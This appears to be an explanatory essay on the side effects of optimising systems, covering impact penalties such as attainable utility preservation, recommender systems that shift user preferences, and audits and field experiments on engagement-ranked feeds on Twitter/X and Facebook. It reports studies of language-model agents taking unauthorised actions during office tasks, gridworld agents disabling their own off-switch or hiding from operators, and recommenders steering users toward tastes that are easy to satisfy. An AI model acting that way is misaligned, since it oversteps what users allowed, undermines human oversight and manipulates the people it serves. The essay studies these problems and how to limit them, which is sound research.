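Once the company has measured the shopkeepers' losses, it is less clear that they are unintended. "Unintended" can mean that nobody expected an effect, or that nobody was trying to produce it. A pub landlord whose music keeps the neighbours awake isn't playing it to wake them, but after their third complaint he can't say he didn't expect it. An effect is a side effect in the second sense if the plan would still work without it. The landlord's plan would still work if the neighbours slept through the music, and the company's would still work if the shopkeepers lost nothing. Their losses are therefore still a side effect, but this no longer excuses the company, because it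 knows about them. Anger may not pass the same test. If a feed gets its replies by making people angry, and the company knows this and keeps the weights, then anger has become a means of getting replies, and the plan would fail if users stayed calm.

### Why a list of things to leave alone is not enough

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. Anything the objective leaves out is at risk, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

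They therefore propose a general penalty for changing the environment, which they call an impact regulariser. One reason to expect it to work is that different tasks have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Another is that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. The second reason is stronger for an office than for a feed, because few people would say that public debate was arranged to suit them before the feed existed.

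The penalty is hard to define. One idea is to penalise the robot according to a measure of how much control it has over its future surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds very little to this measure, because it gives the robot only two choices, to press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to break the vase now so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

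### Three baselines

To penalise change, engineers have to choose a baseline to compare the present state with. An obvious choice is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot only has to reach a certain square, and can do so without touching the dish. But if the customer eats the sushi, the room differs from its starting state, so a robot with this penalty took the dish off the belt.

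The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi without the robot, so the robot has no reason to interfere. In another test, though, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact. The robot therefore put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

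A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing from then on. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the robot has no reason to put it back on the belt. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase that the robot has just put on a belt is still whole a moment later. This baseline can also fail to penalise avoidable damage. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

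An invented example shows how much the measured effect can depend on the baseline. Suppose that politics made up 10 per cent of a user's reading in January and 20 per cent by June with the feed. Without the feed, an election would have raised the share to 16 per cent by June. If the company switched the ranker off in June, the share would fall to 19 per cent in the following week. The feed's effect is 10 percentage points compared with the starting state, 4 points compared with inaction throughout, and 1 point compared with inaction from June onwards. The last figure may help the company decide what to do next week, but it does not measure what the feed has done since January.

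For a feed, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be, because the app has to show something. Studies of real feeds usually use a chronological feed as the baseline. Similarly, a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop, so Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing its behaviour with a cautious policy that people already know to be safe.

### Attainable utility preservation

Engineers also need a way to measure distance from the baseline. They could check whether the system can still return to it, but a robot would then get the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since it can't undo either. Krakovna and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind failed to stop a robot from pushing a box into a corner, whichever baseline they used.

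Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the system could still achieve if it had some other goal. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one its designers would have chosen if they had thought more carefully. So a robot that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will tend to preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one isn't on the list. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. With an average over the other goals, the score of an action a in situation s is

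score = R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R is the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ is the most reward the system could still get for goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing. λ sets how large the penalty for a change is. Turner and colleagues describe it loosely as the designer's estimate of how wrong the reward might be.

Take two invented rankers. Ranker A earns 10 and shifts what could be achieved on three other goals by 4, 1 and 1. Ranker B earns 9 and shifts them by 1, 0 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the scores are

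A: 10 − (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 8

B: 9 − (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 8.5

so the company should choose B. If λ is below two thirds, A wins. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ, at which the system does almost nothing, and lowering it until the system is useful.

The absolute-value bars in the formula mean that a gain in ability is penalised as much as a loss. Gains are included because a penalty on losses alone would not apply to a robot that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve more than one they have switched off. But penalising gains also penalises improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this can discourage a system from making changes that people want.

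AUP also measures what the system could achieve, which may differ from how people are doing. Suppose a ranker keeps the nurse awake until one in the morning. If the ranker could still help her sleep just as well tomorrow, the penalty will be small, however tired she is today.

### How AUP performed in tests

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five small grid worlds, including a crate-pushing test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent earned its reward by reaching a goal square or, in one test, by rescuing a vase. The researchers also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, which fell if the agent caused a particular side effect.

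| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Inaction from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
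| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

*AUP with each baseline, from Turner and colleagues.*

For each of the other goals, the program assigned a random value to every state of the grid. It usually used 30 of these goals, though as few as five were enough. None of them described a crate or a vase, so their success is good evidence that goals in these worlds depend on the same things.

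The evidence for the off-switch result is weaker. The agents in the last three columns had a perfect model of their world and looked nine steps ahead, but a version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with a starting-state baseline, and their agent left its switch alone, so the result seems to depend on details of the program as well as on the baseline.

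In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in larger simulated worlds and found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest drop in task performance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adopts the method to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour when the designer may have got the reward wrong.

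### Side effects of language model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a more direct approach with language models that use office software. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every run for actions the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong recipient. Such actions occurred in 15.2 per cent of runs. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent still changed something without permission, and a test that checked only for success would have passed them.

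The baseline here is what the user allowed. This makes the test precise, but it depends on the researchers being able to specify what was permitted for each task, which Amodei and colleagues thought impractical for a robot in an ordinary room. The test also counts different kinds of fault together. In tasks with an ambiguous request, 38.8 per cent of runs broke the rules, compared with an average of 8.4 per cent in the others. An assistant that emails the wrong Anna has misunderstood its task, which is closer to a malfunction than to breaking a vase while doing the task properly.

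Asking which Anna the user meant would prevent many of these errors, but none of the models trained in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous. The paper also describes safeguards outside the model. A common standard for connecting models to software lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the label is only advisory. A separate system blocks actions that are hard to reverse, which is close to AUP because an irreversible action usually makes other goals unachievable.

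### When the system changes the user

Unlike vases, people have opinions about what should happen to them. A feed can change what its users like, and their new tastes then determine how well it scores.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a program that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. It might drive away users whose clicks are hard to guess, or strengthen an interest it can already predict. Russell blamed this mechanism for extremism, and the three researchers built a small simulation of news readers to study it.

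In the simulation, showing a reader an article always increases that reader's interest in similar ones. Readers come back more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click. One version also ran 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, the selected ones had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without selection.

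Selection favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had made their readers more predictable, even though nobody had altered the objective and no single recommender was planning ahead. A company that tries out several rankers for a month and keeps the best performer is selecting in a similar way. The researchers tried moving recommenders between groups of readers so that none would benefit from having changed its readers. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

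*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders that look ahead with ones that do not. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably. The researchers scored each item a user picked against the user's tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. When training with a penalty, they gave the three scores equal weight.

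| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

*Average total scores for simulated users, from Carroll and colleagues.*

The recommender that looked ahead got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy, and users ended up choosing things their former selves would not have wanted. With the penalty, it stayed much closer to what they would have liked anyway. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30 per cent. The improvement in the other two columns is unsurprising, because training rewarded those scores. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices.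 This result is more useful, because such a model is all that a real company would have.

Both simulations assume that recommendations change tastes, so they can't show how often this happens. Results also depend heavily on a model's assumptions. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, cite an earlier model in which a recommender made opinions more extreme. In their own model, populations that began neutral became more polarised, those that began polarised did not become more so, and viral posts reduced polarisation. Among recommenders that plan ahead, De Pasquale and colleagues regard those trained by reinforcement learning as largely experimental and not yet in wide use.

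### Why a penalty on all change goes too far

The obvious remedy, penalising a feed for every change in its users, would treat good and bad changes alike. Suppose a man who distrusts a vaccine changes his mind after reading a careful account of the evidence, while his brother is swayed by a run of conspiracy videos. If their views have moved equally far, the penalty is the same. A feed would also be penalised for getting a teenager interested in birds. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, changing people may be the entire purpose.

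Such a penalty can itself do harm if its baseline is the user's original tastes. The robot in the sushi restaurant stopped the customer from eating, and a feed with this penalty would have an incentive to hide a friend's good argument because it might change the user's mind. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2022 against a system that actively keeps people's preferences as they are.

Two years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways to choose which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. In one example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first conspiracy post, which scores −100, but once it has changed him, each further post scores +100. The total is positive from the third post on, so the system gains by converting him. A system that serves Bob's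 original preferences doesn't convert him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he signed up, it keeps him one, and draws him back if he begins to have doubts.

They also tried allowing only policies that let a person's preferences develop as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, only doing nothing qualified. A more permissive rule allows influence if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. Teaching somebody to read might pass. But in Bob's case this rule also allows only inaction, because the two Bobs disagree.

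Krueger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by distinguishing between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Removing the incentive leaves room for people to change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. The usual way to remove it is to have the system consider only the next choice, so that it gains nothing from later changes. Such a system can still favour clickbait, which wins the next click but damages trust afterwards. In the 2022 simulation, the short-sighted recommender also shifted people's tastes, though less than the one that looked ahead.

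A measure of change may be more useful as an alarm than as a penalty. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2022 that companies should investigate when a recommender moves users' tastes far from where they would otherwise have gone. An investigation could show how the change came about. A user who has read arguments she could check is in a different position from one who has seen the same false story forty times, because repetition alone can make a story seem true.

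## How the side effects of engagement-ranked news feeds have been studied

Researchers who study a real feed have to estimate what its users would have seen, felt or believed with a different feed, because nobody observed it. Counting likes is not enough. Suppose angry posts get twice as many likes as calm ones. Readers may enjoy anger, they may have chosen to follow angry people, or the ranking may have shown the angry posts to twice as many of them. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, which uses data from 2007 to 2019, points out that researchers cannot separate engagement from exposure unless they know how many people saw each post.

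Researchers outside the companies have mostly used two methods to get round this. In an audit, they compare the feed a platform would show someone with another feed the same person could have had at that moment, which shows what ranking adds. In a field experiment, they randomly assign people to different feeds and later ask them questions, which can show how ranking affects readers. Its effects on the people who write the posts are harder to study.

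### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that the person could not see them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

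Both lists belong to the same person at the same moment, so her politics, her mood and the day's news cannot explain a difference between them. Her choice of accounts to follow cannot explain it either, at least in the short run.

The researchers express each difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological one.

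| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in SD |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Strength of the tweet's political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
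| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

*From Milli and colleagues. The out-group is the opposing political side.*

Participants might have read anger into tweets by people they dislike, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets. The model had no access to pictures or linked pages, but its labels led to broadly the same results. In a separate audit, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) also found that the ranked feed selected more emotional tweets than the chronological one.

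Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave people happier but less angry, because companies test their rankings partly by whether users come back.

The ratings in the last two rows are the most relevant to engagement as an objective. In Twitter's own trials, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet the people who gave these ratings barely preferred its tweets overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without the ranking. Economists often trust behaviour over answers like these, because people may tell a researcher what they think they ought to want. That is a reasonable worry about any single answer, but it does not explain why the same people, answering the same question, were less keen on the political tweets the ranking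 had picked.

### A feed ranked by what users say they want

The researchers built a hypothetical feed for each participant from that person's ratings of about twenty tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, then took the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility, more happiness, and weaker political leanings.

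But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the opposing side stayed about as common. A Democrat with this feed would see fewer tweets from Republicans but about as many attacks on them. People who chose it would be deliberately choosing an echo chamber. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the ranked feed and the preference feed, so nothing in the audit suggests that the preference feed would make people think better of their opponents.

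The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from the reader's opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell substantially and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise.

Asking people about one tweet at a time may also miss part of what they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged a feed as a whole, for example by whether it balanced different perspectives. Someone could turn down every post from the other party when asked about each one and still want some of them in their feed.

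The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, which somewhat limits all of these results. In the sample, 53 per cent were under 35 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 per cent and 43 per cent of Twitter users in a national election survey.

### Users' values and the values a feed promotes

People can want to see a post for passing reasons, so another study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with what users say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected the users' For You feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled which of Schwartz's 19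 values each post expressed.

The researchers estimated how the values in a post were related to its promotion into X's For You feed. They included only posts from accounts that users followed, not the posts by strangers that X mixes in, so the estimate isolates how the ranking affects material that users had, in effect, asked for.

X promoted posts that expressed the values Schwartz calls conservation (tradition, following rules and the security of society). It held back posts about caring for others and, less strongly, about protecting nature.

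To compare this pattern with each person's own values, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a woman ranks caring first, then tradition, independence of thought and achievement, while a feed promotes tradition most, then independence of thought, achievement and caring. The differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 12, and ρ is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The result is negative because the feed puts her top value last, even though it keeps the other three in her order.

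Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking promoted had a weak but clearly negative correlation with people's own values, averaging −0.15.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values that users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
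| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

*Average rank correlations, from Epstein and colleagues.*

When the researchers repeated the study, Democrats' stated values again had a clearly negative correlation with what the ranking promoted (−0.20), but Republicans' had a slightly positive one (0.04). The safe conclusion is that the ranking went against Democrats' stated values and had little relation to Republicans'. The estimates of what X promotes come from a regression across users, so the party gap may be partly due to X promoting tradition and security to nearly everyone, which would suit Republicans better.

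A negative correlation also doesn't show that people disliked what they saw. Someone who values caring for others most may still open the app to read about football or a nearby burglary. Milli and colleagues asked users directly and found that they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, though not the political ones.

### Why replies may matter so much

Epstein and colleagues think the mismatch comes from replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to object. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, one reply counted as much as 27 likes. If all the other engagement had been likes, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the weighted total.

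This could create a loop in which a Democrat replies to a post that angers her, the model learns that she replies to such posts, and the feed shows her more of them. On this account, Republicans are less affected because the posts they reply to are closer to their own views. Epstein and colleagues also found that posts with high engagement across the platform tended to fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

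The evidence for the loop is thin. It comes from about 65 replies, or 6.8 per cent of the 961 labelled acts of engagement that the researchers had from 149 people. They only observed the replies, and they say the mechanism still needs to be tested by experiment. In an interview with 404 Media, Epstein declined to guess why the parties differ. The reason could be the amount of right-wing material on X or a difference in who likes to argue.

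Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, gave the study some support. He wrote in response that the prediction of replies had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait" (posts written to provoke anger), and that X knew this. According to 404 Media, he added that X had since changed how it treats replies. Outsiders cannot check his figures, but he had no obvious reason to invent the fault. If X did make the change, the study describes the 2024 feed better than the present one.

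### Turning the ranking on and off

Participants in Milli's study thought slightly worse of their political opponents just after reading a tweet. Researchers cannot tell from an audit whether that feeling lasted three minutes or three months.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the feed changes opinions. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each one to a feed at random, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

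The experiment tested two different changes, depending on which feed participants had used before it began. The 1,206 who had used the chronological feed were randomly assigned either to keep it or to turn the ranking on. The other 3,759 had used the ranked feed, and some of them were assigned to turn the ranking off.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Turned ranking on | Effect of turning it on | Effect of turning it off |
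|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

*Effects in percentage points, from Gauthier and colleagues. The last column covers people who had used the ranked feed before. The first row is an average score, and the last comes from the smaller number of participants whose followed accounts the researchers could collect.*

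Turning the ranking on moved people's views on current issues in a conservative direction. The size of the shift is uncertain because only 1,206 people were included in these results. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations. With so many survey questions, a few differences will look significant by chance. To guard against that, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations. If the ranking had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

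The ranking did not measurably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. Someone who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks might view Zelensky more harshly but have the same party loyalties as in July.

Turning the ranking off had no statistically significant effects. Sample size is unlikely to be the reason, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people and was better able to detect a shift of 5 points.

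### Why turning the ranking off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. They used another browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, and their share hardly differed. Posts by political activists made up 27.3 per cent of the ranked feed and 21.5 per cent of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3 and 26.7 per cent respectively.

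Someone who turns on engagement ranking therefore sees more posts by activists and may follow one of them. If she later switches to a chronological feed, she will still see that activist's posts, because the feed shows the accounts she follows.

The researchers tested this by reconstructing the chronological feeds that people would have had at the end of the experiment. Among those who began with the chronological feed, people who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks would have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who did not switch. This is the most persuasive part of the explanation because it is based on what people did, not just on what they told a survey.

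It may not be the whole explanation, however. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated and used X more for serious news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, but reweighting cannot account for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one reads. The ranked feed was X's default, so many of these users may also have tried it before and left. If so, the experiment measured the effect of returning to it, which might differ from the effect of seeing it for the first time.

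The shift also seems to have occurred among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views were largely unchanged, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. In Epstein's data, the ranking contradicts Democrats' values most. A feed can apparently persuade users who were already sympathetic while irritating others without persuading them.

The shift was a side effect only if X's managers didn't intend it, and a field experiment can't measure their intentions. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. They also cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content after Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Ranking posts by replies and reposts could produce such a tilt without anyone intending it.

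### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The X results surprised people partly because a much larger project had found nothing similar. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported that these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but that their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over three months. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises two further experiments from the project with the same outcome. In one, the researchers showed users less content from politically like-minded sources, and in the other they showed them fewer reshared posts.

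These results conflict with the X experiment less than they seem to. The Facebook experiment turned the ranking off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that on X. The Facebook experiment did not test turning the ranking on for people who had been without it, so it can't show whether Facebook's feed had shifted opinions before the experiment.

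Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the experiment's published conclusions did not account for temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, people who kept the ranked feed therefore had an unusually cautious version of it. A finding that the ranked feed exposed people to little misinformation may not apply when Facebook uses its usual ranking.

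The objection is serious for the results on exposure to misinformation, but its implications for the results on attitudes are less clear. People who moved to the chronological feed lost both the usual ranking and, for those weeks, the extra protection. The two losses may have pushed their opinions in opposite directions and cancelled out, or neither may have had much influence. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

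Timing could also matter because recently formed opinions may be easier to change than long-held ones. Munger, a political scientist who discussed the Meta studies in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, remarks that it is extremely difficult to change how people vote for president. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are also hard to change, and they did not shift in the X experiment either. The opinions that did shift there were about an investigation and a foreign war, and many people had formed them recently.

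Experiments in which people leave a platform fit Gauthier's explanation. One found that Americans who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts people follow, so it should have a larger effect than changing the feed. But it also removes personal photographs, arguments with relatives and an hour of sitting down, and losing any of these could have reduced polarisation.

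### What ranking does to the supply of posts

All of these experiments treat the set of posts as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect. When a ranking gives some messages more readers, people who post learn which messages spread, and the range of messages available to everyone gradually changes. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with an environment in which some organisms leave more offspring than others.

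In the nurse's town, for example, the local newspaper editor's story about the quarrel got forty replies, and her story about the library's new opening hours got two. If she sends a reporter back to the quarrel the following week, every reader gets a second story about it, including those who use a chronological feed or buy the paper in a shop. This can happen without any reader's opinions changing. Clementson concludes that the whole supply of information could be seriously harmed even if the evidence of short-term persuasion is weak or mixed.

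His article is a commentary with no new data, so the strength of its argument depends on two factual claims: that ranking by engagement favours some kinds of message over others, and that people who post respond by producing more of the favoured kinds.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested the claim about ranking by building a small news site. In the main experiment, 1,534 Americans visited it one after another. Each saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the order of the list for the next visitor.

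In the plain version of the site, a click added 1 point to an article, a like or share added nothing, and everybody saw the same list. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points, and visitors on the left, in the centre and on the right each saw a list based only on what people in their own group did.

In an earlier experiment with 432 people in May and June 2025, people with strong views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, while the others did so 30 to 40 per cent of the time. If a click earns an article one point and a like or share earns it 100, a hundred clicks bring 5,100 points at a rate of 50 per cent and 3,600 at 35 per cent. A reader with strong views therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence on the list per click as other readers. Position adds to the effect, because moving up one place made an article about 1.09 times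 as likely to get a click. Over nine places, that makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one.

Left-leaning and right-leaning visitors clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often in the version that rewarded likes and shares than in the plain version. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 out of ten in the plain version to 3.9 on the list for the left and 5.5 on the list for the right. Visitors in the centre did not change their clicks significantly.

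The experiment is good evidence that such a ranking can move extreme material up the feed without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from rewarding likes and shares, because the second version also separated the groups, and that separation mattered more in the researchers' simulations. A reward of 100 is also far larger than the weights X gives to likes and reposts. Each version had only three independent runs per topic, too few for a statistical test that treats each run as one observation. The paper's tests instead use single clicks or blocks of clicks, which influence one another, though the result held for blocks of 10 to 50 clicks.

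The ten articles in this experiment were written before the first visitor arrived, so it couldn't test how writers respond to feedback. The Swaddle's *How Retweets and Likes on Social Media ‘Reward’ Moral Outrage* describes research on this question by William Brady, Molly Crockett and others, published in 2021. Twitter users who got more likes and retweets after expressing outrage expressed more of it later. When the likes and retweets doubled, later outrage rose by 2 to 3 per cent. That is a small change, but people who post every day get such feedback many times. Users with politically moderate friends and followers were more sensitive to it.

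Likes come from other people, so some of this would happen with a chronological feed too. Ranking strengthens the effect by showing posts that get a response to more people. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of the research, describes a loop in which people repeat the behaviour an algorithm rewards because they want attention and status. It cites the history of Facebook's ranking as evidence that engineers have little control over where such a loop leads.

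Munger goes further and considers feedback from audiences to producers by far the largest effect of social media. He bases this on his own model of supply and demand, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a measurement. Together, this work makes Clementson's argument plausible, but it does not measure how much angrier or less accurate ranking has made the posts on any platform.

### Why the findings differ

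Some of the disagreement between these studies reflects differences between the feeds they examined. Facebook and X have different owners, users and ranking formulas, the data come from various times between 2020 and 2024, and either company can change its formula during a study without telling anyone. Each result therefore describes one platform as it was during the study period.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Researchers can reconstruct a chronological feed, which makes it a convenient baseline, but it isn't neutral. An account that posts fifty times a day takes up fifty places in it, which may partly explain why news organisations have such a large share. Ranking also affects the baseline over time. The 60 per cent rise in conservative posts occurred in people's chronological feeds after only seven weeks. If someone has used the ranked feed for years, an audit that compares her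 two feeds will miss any changes ranking has already made to which accounts she follows. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so their figures may understate the total effect.

Chronological feeds, the baseline for comparison, are also becoming harder to find. Zvi (2026) reports in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that X now offers a version of the Following feed sorted by popularity, and that users must manually select the option to see the newest posts first. A researcher who compares the For You and Following tabs without changing this setting could be comparing two ranked feeds.

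Studies also disagree because they measure different things at different times. A tweet can easily annoy someone within seconds, but a view on an investigation takes longer to change, and a person's party may not change in a decade. The same feed could change how annoyed people feel and slightly shift their opinions without changing their party. Gauthier's trial found something close to that for opinions and party.

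Trials that randomly assign individuals to different feeds cannot detect effects that reach both groups equally, however large the sample. Suppose the posts on a platform would average 20 out of 100 for hostility if nobody had ever ranked them. Writers become harsher in response to ranking, which raises the average to 30. The ranked feed then selects the harshest posts, so its users see an average of 35, while users of an unranked feed see 30. A trial comparing the two groups would find an effect of 5. The full effect is 15, but the comparison misses the 10-point rise that both groups experienced.

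To detect that part, researchers would have to vary the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, such as towns or countries. Only the company could do this, and the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures shows what can go wrong when a company runs the system that researchers are studying. Researchers could instead compare a platform before and after it changes its ranking formula. In 2018, for instance, Facebook gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, which D'Ignazi and colleagues liken to the rewards in their experiment. But such a comparison would also include the effects of any elections, wars or scandals around the same time.

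Nearly all of this research leaves out people who don't use the platform being studied. A shopkeeper who loses business because of a quarrel on an app they have never opened would not appear in an audit of feeds or in either arm of a trial.

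## How the side effects of news feeds can be controlled

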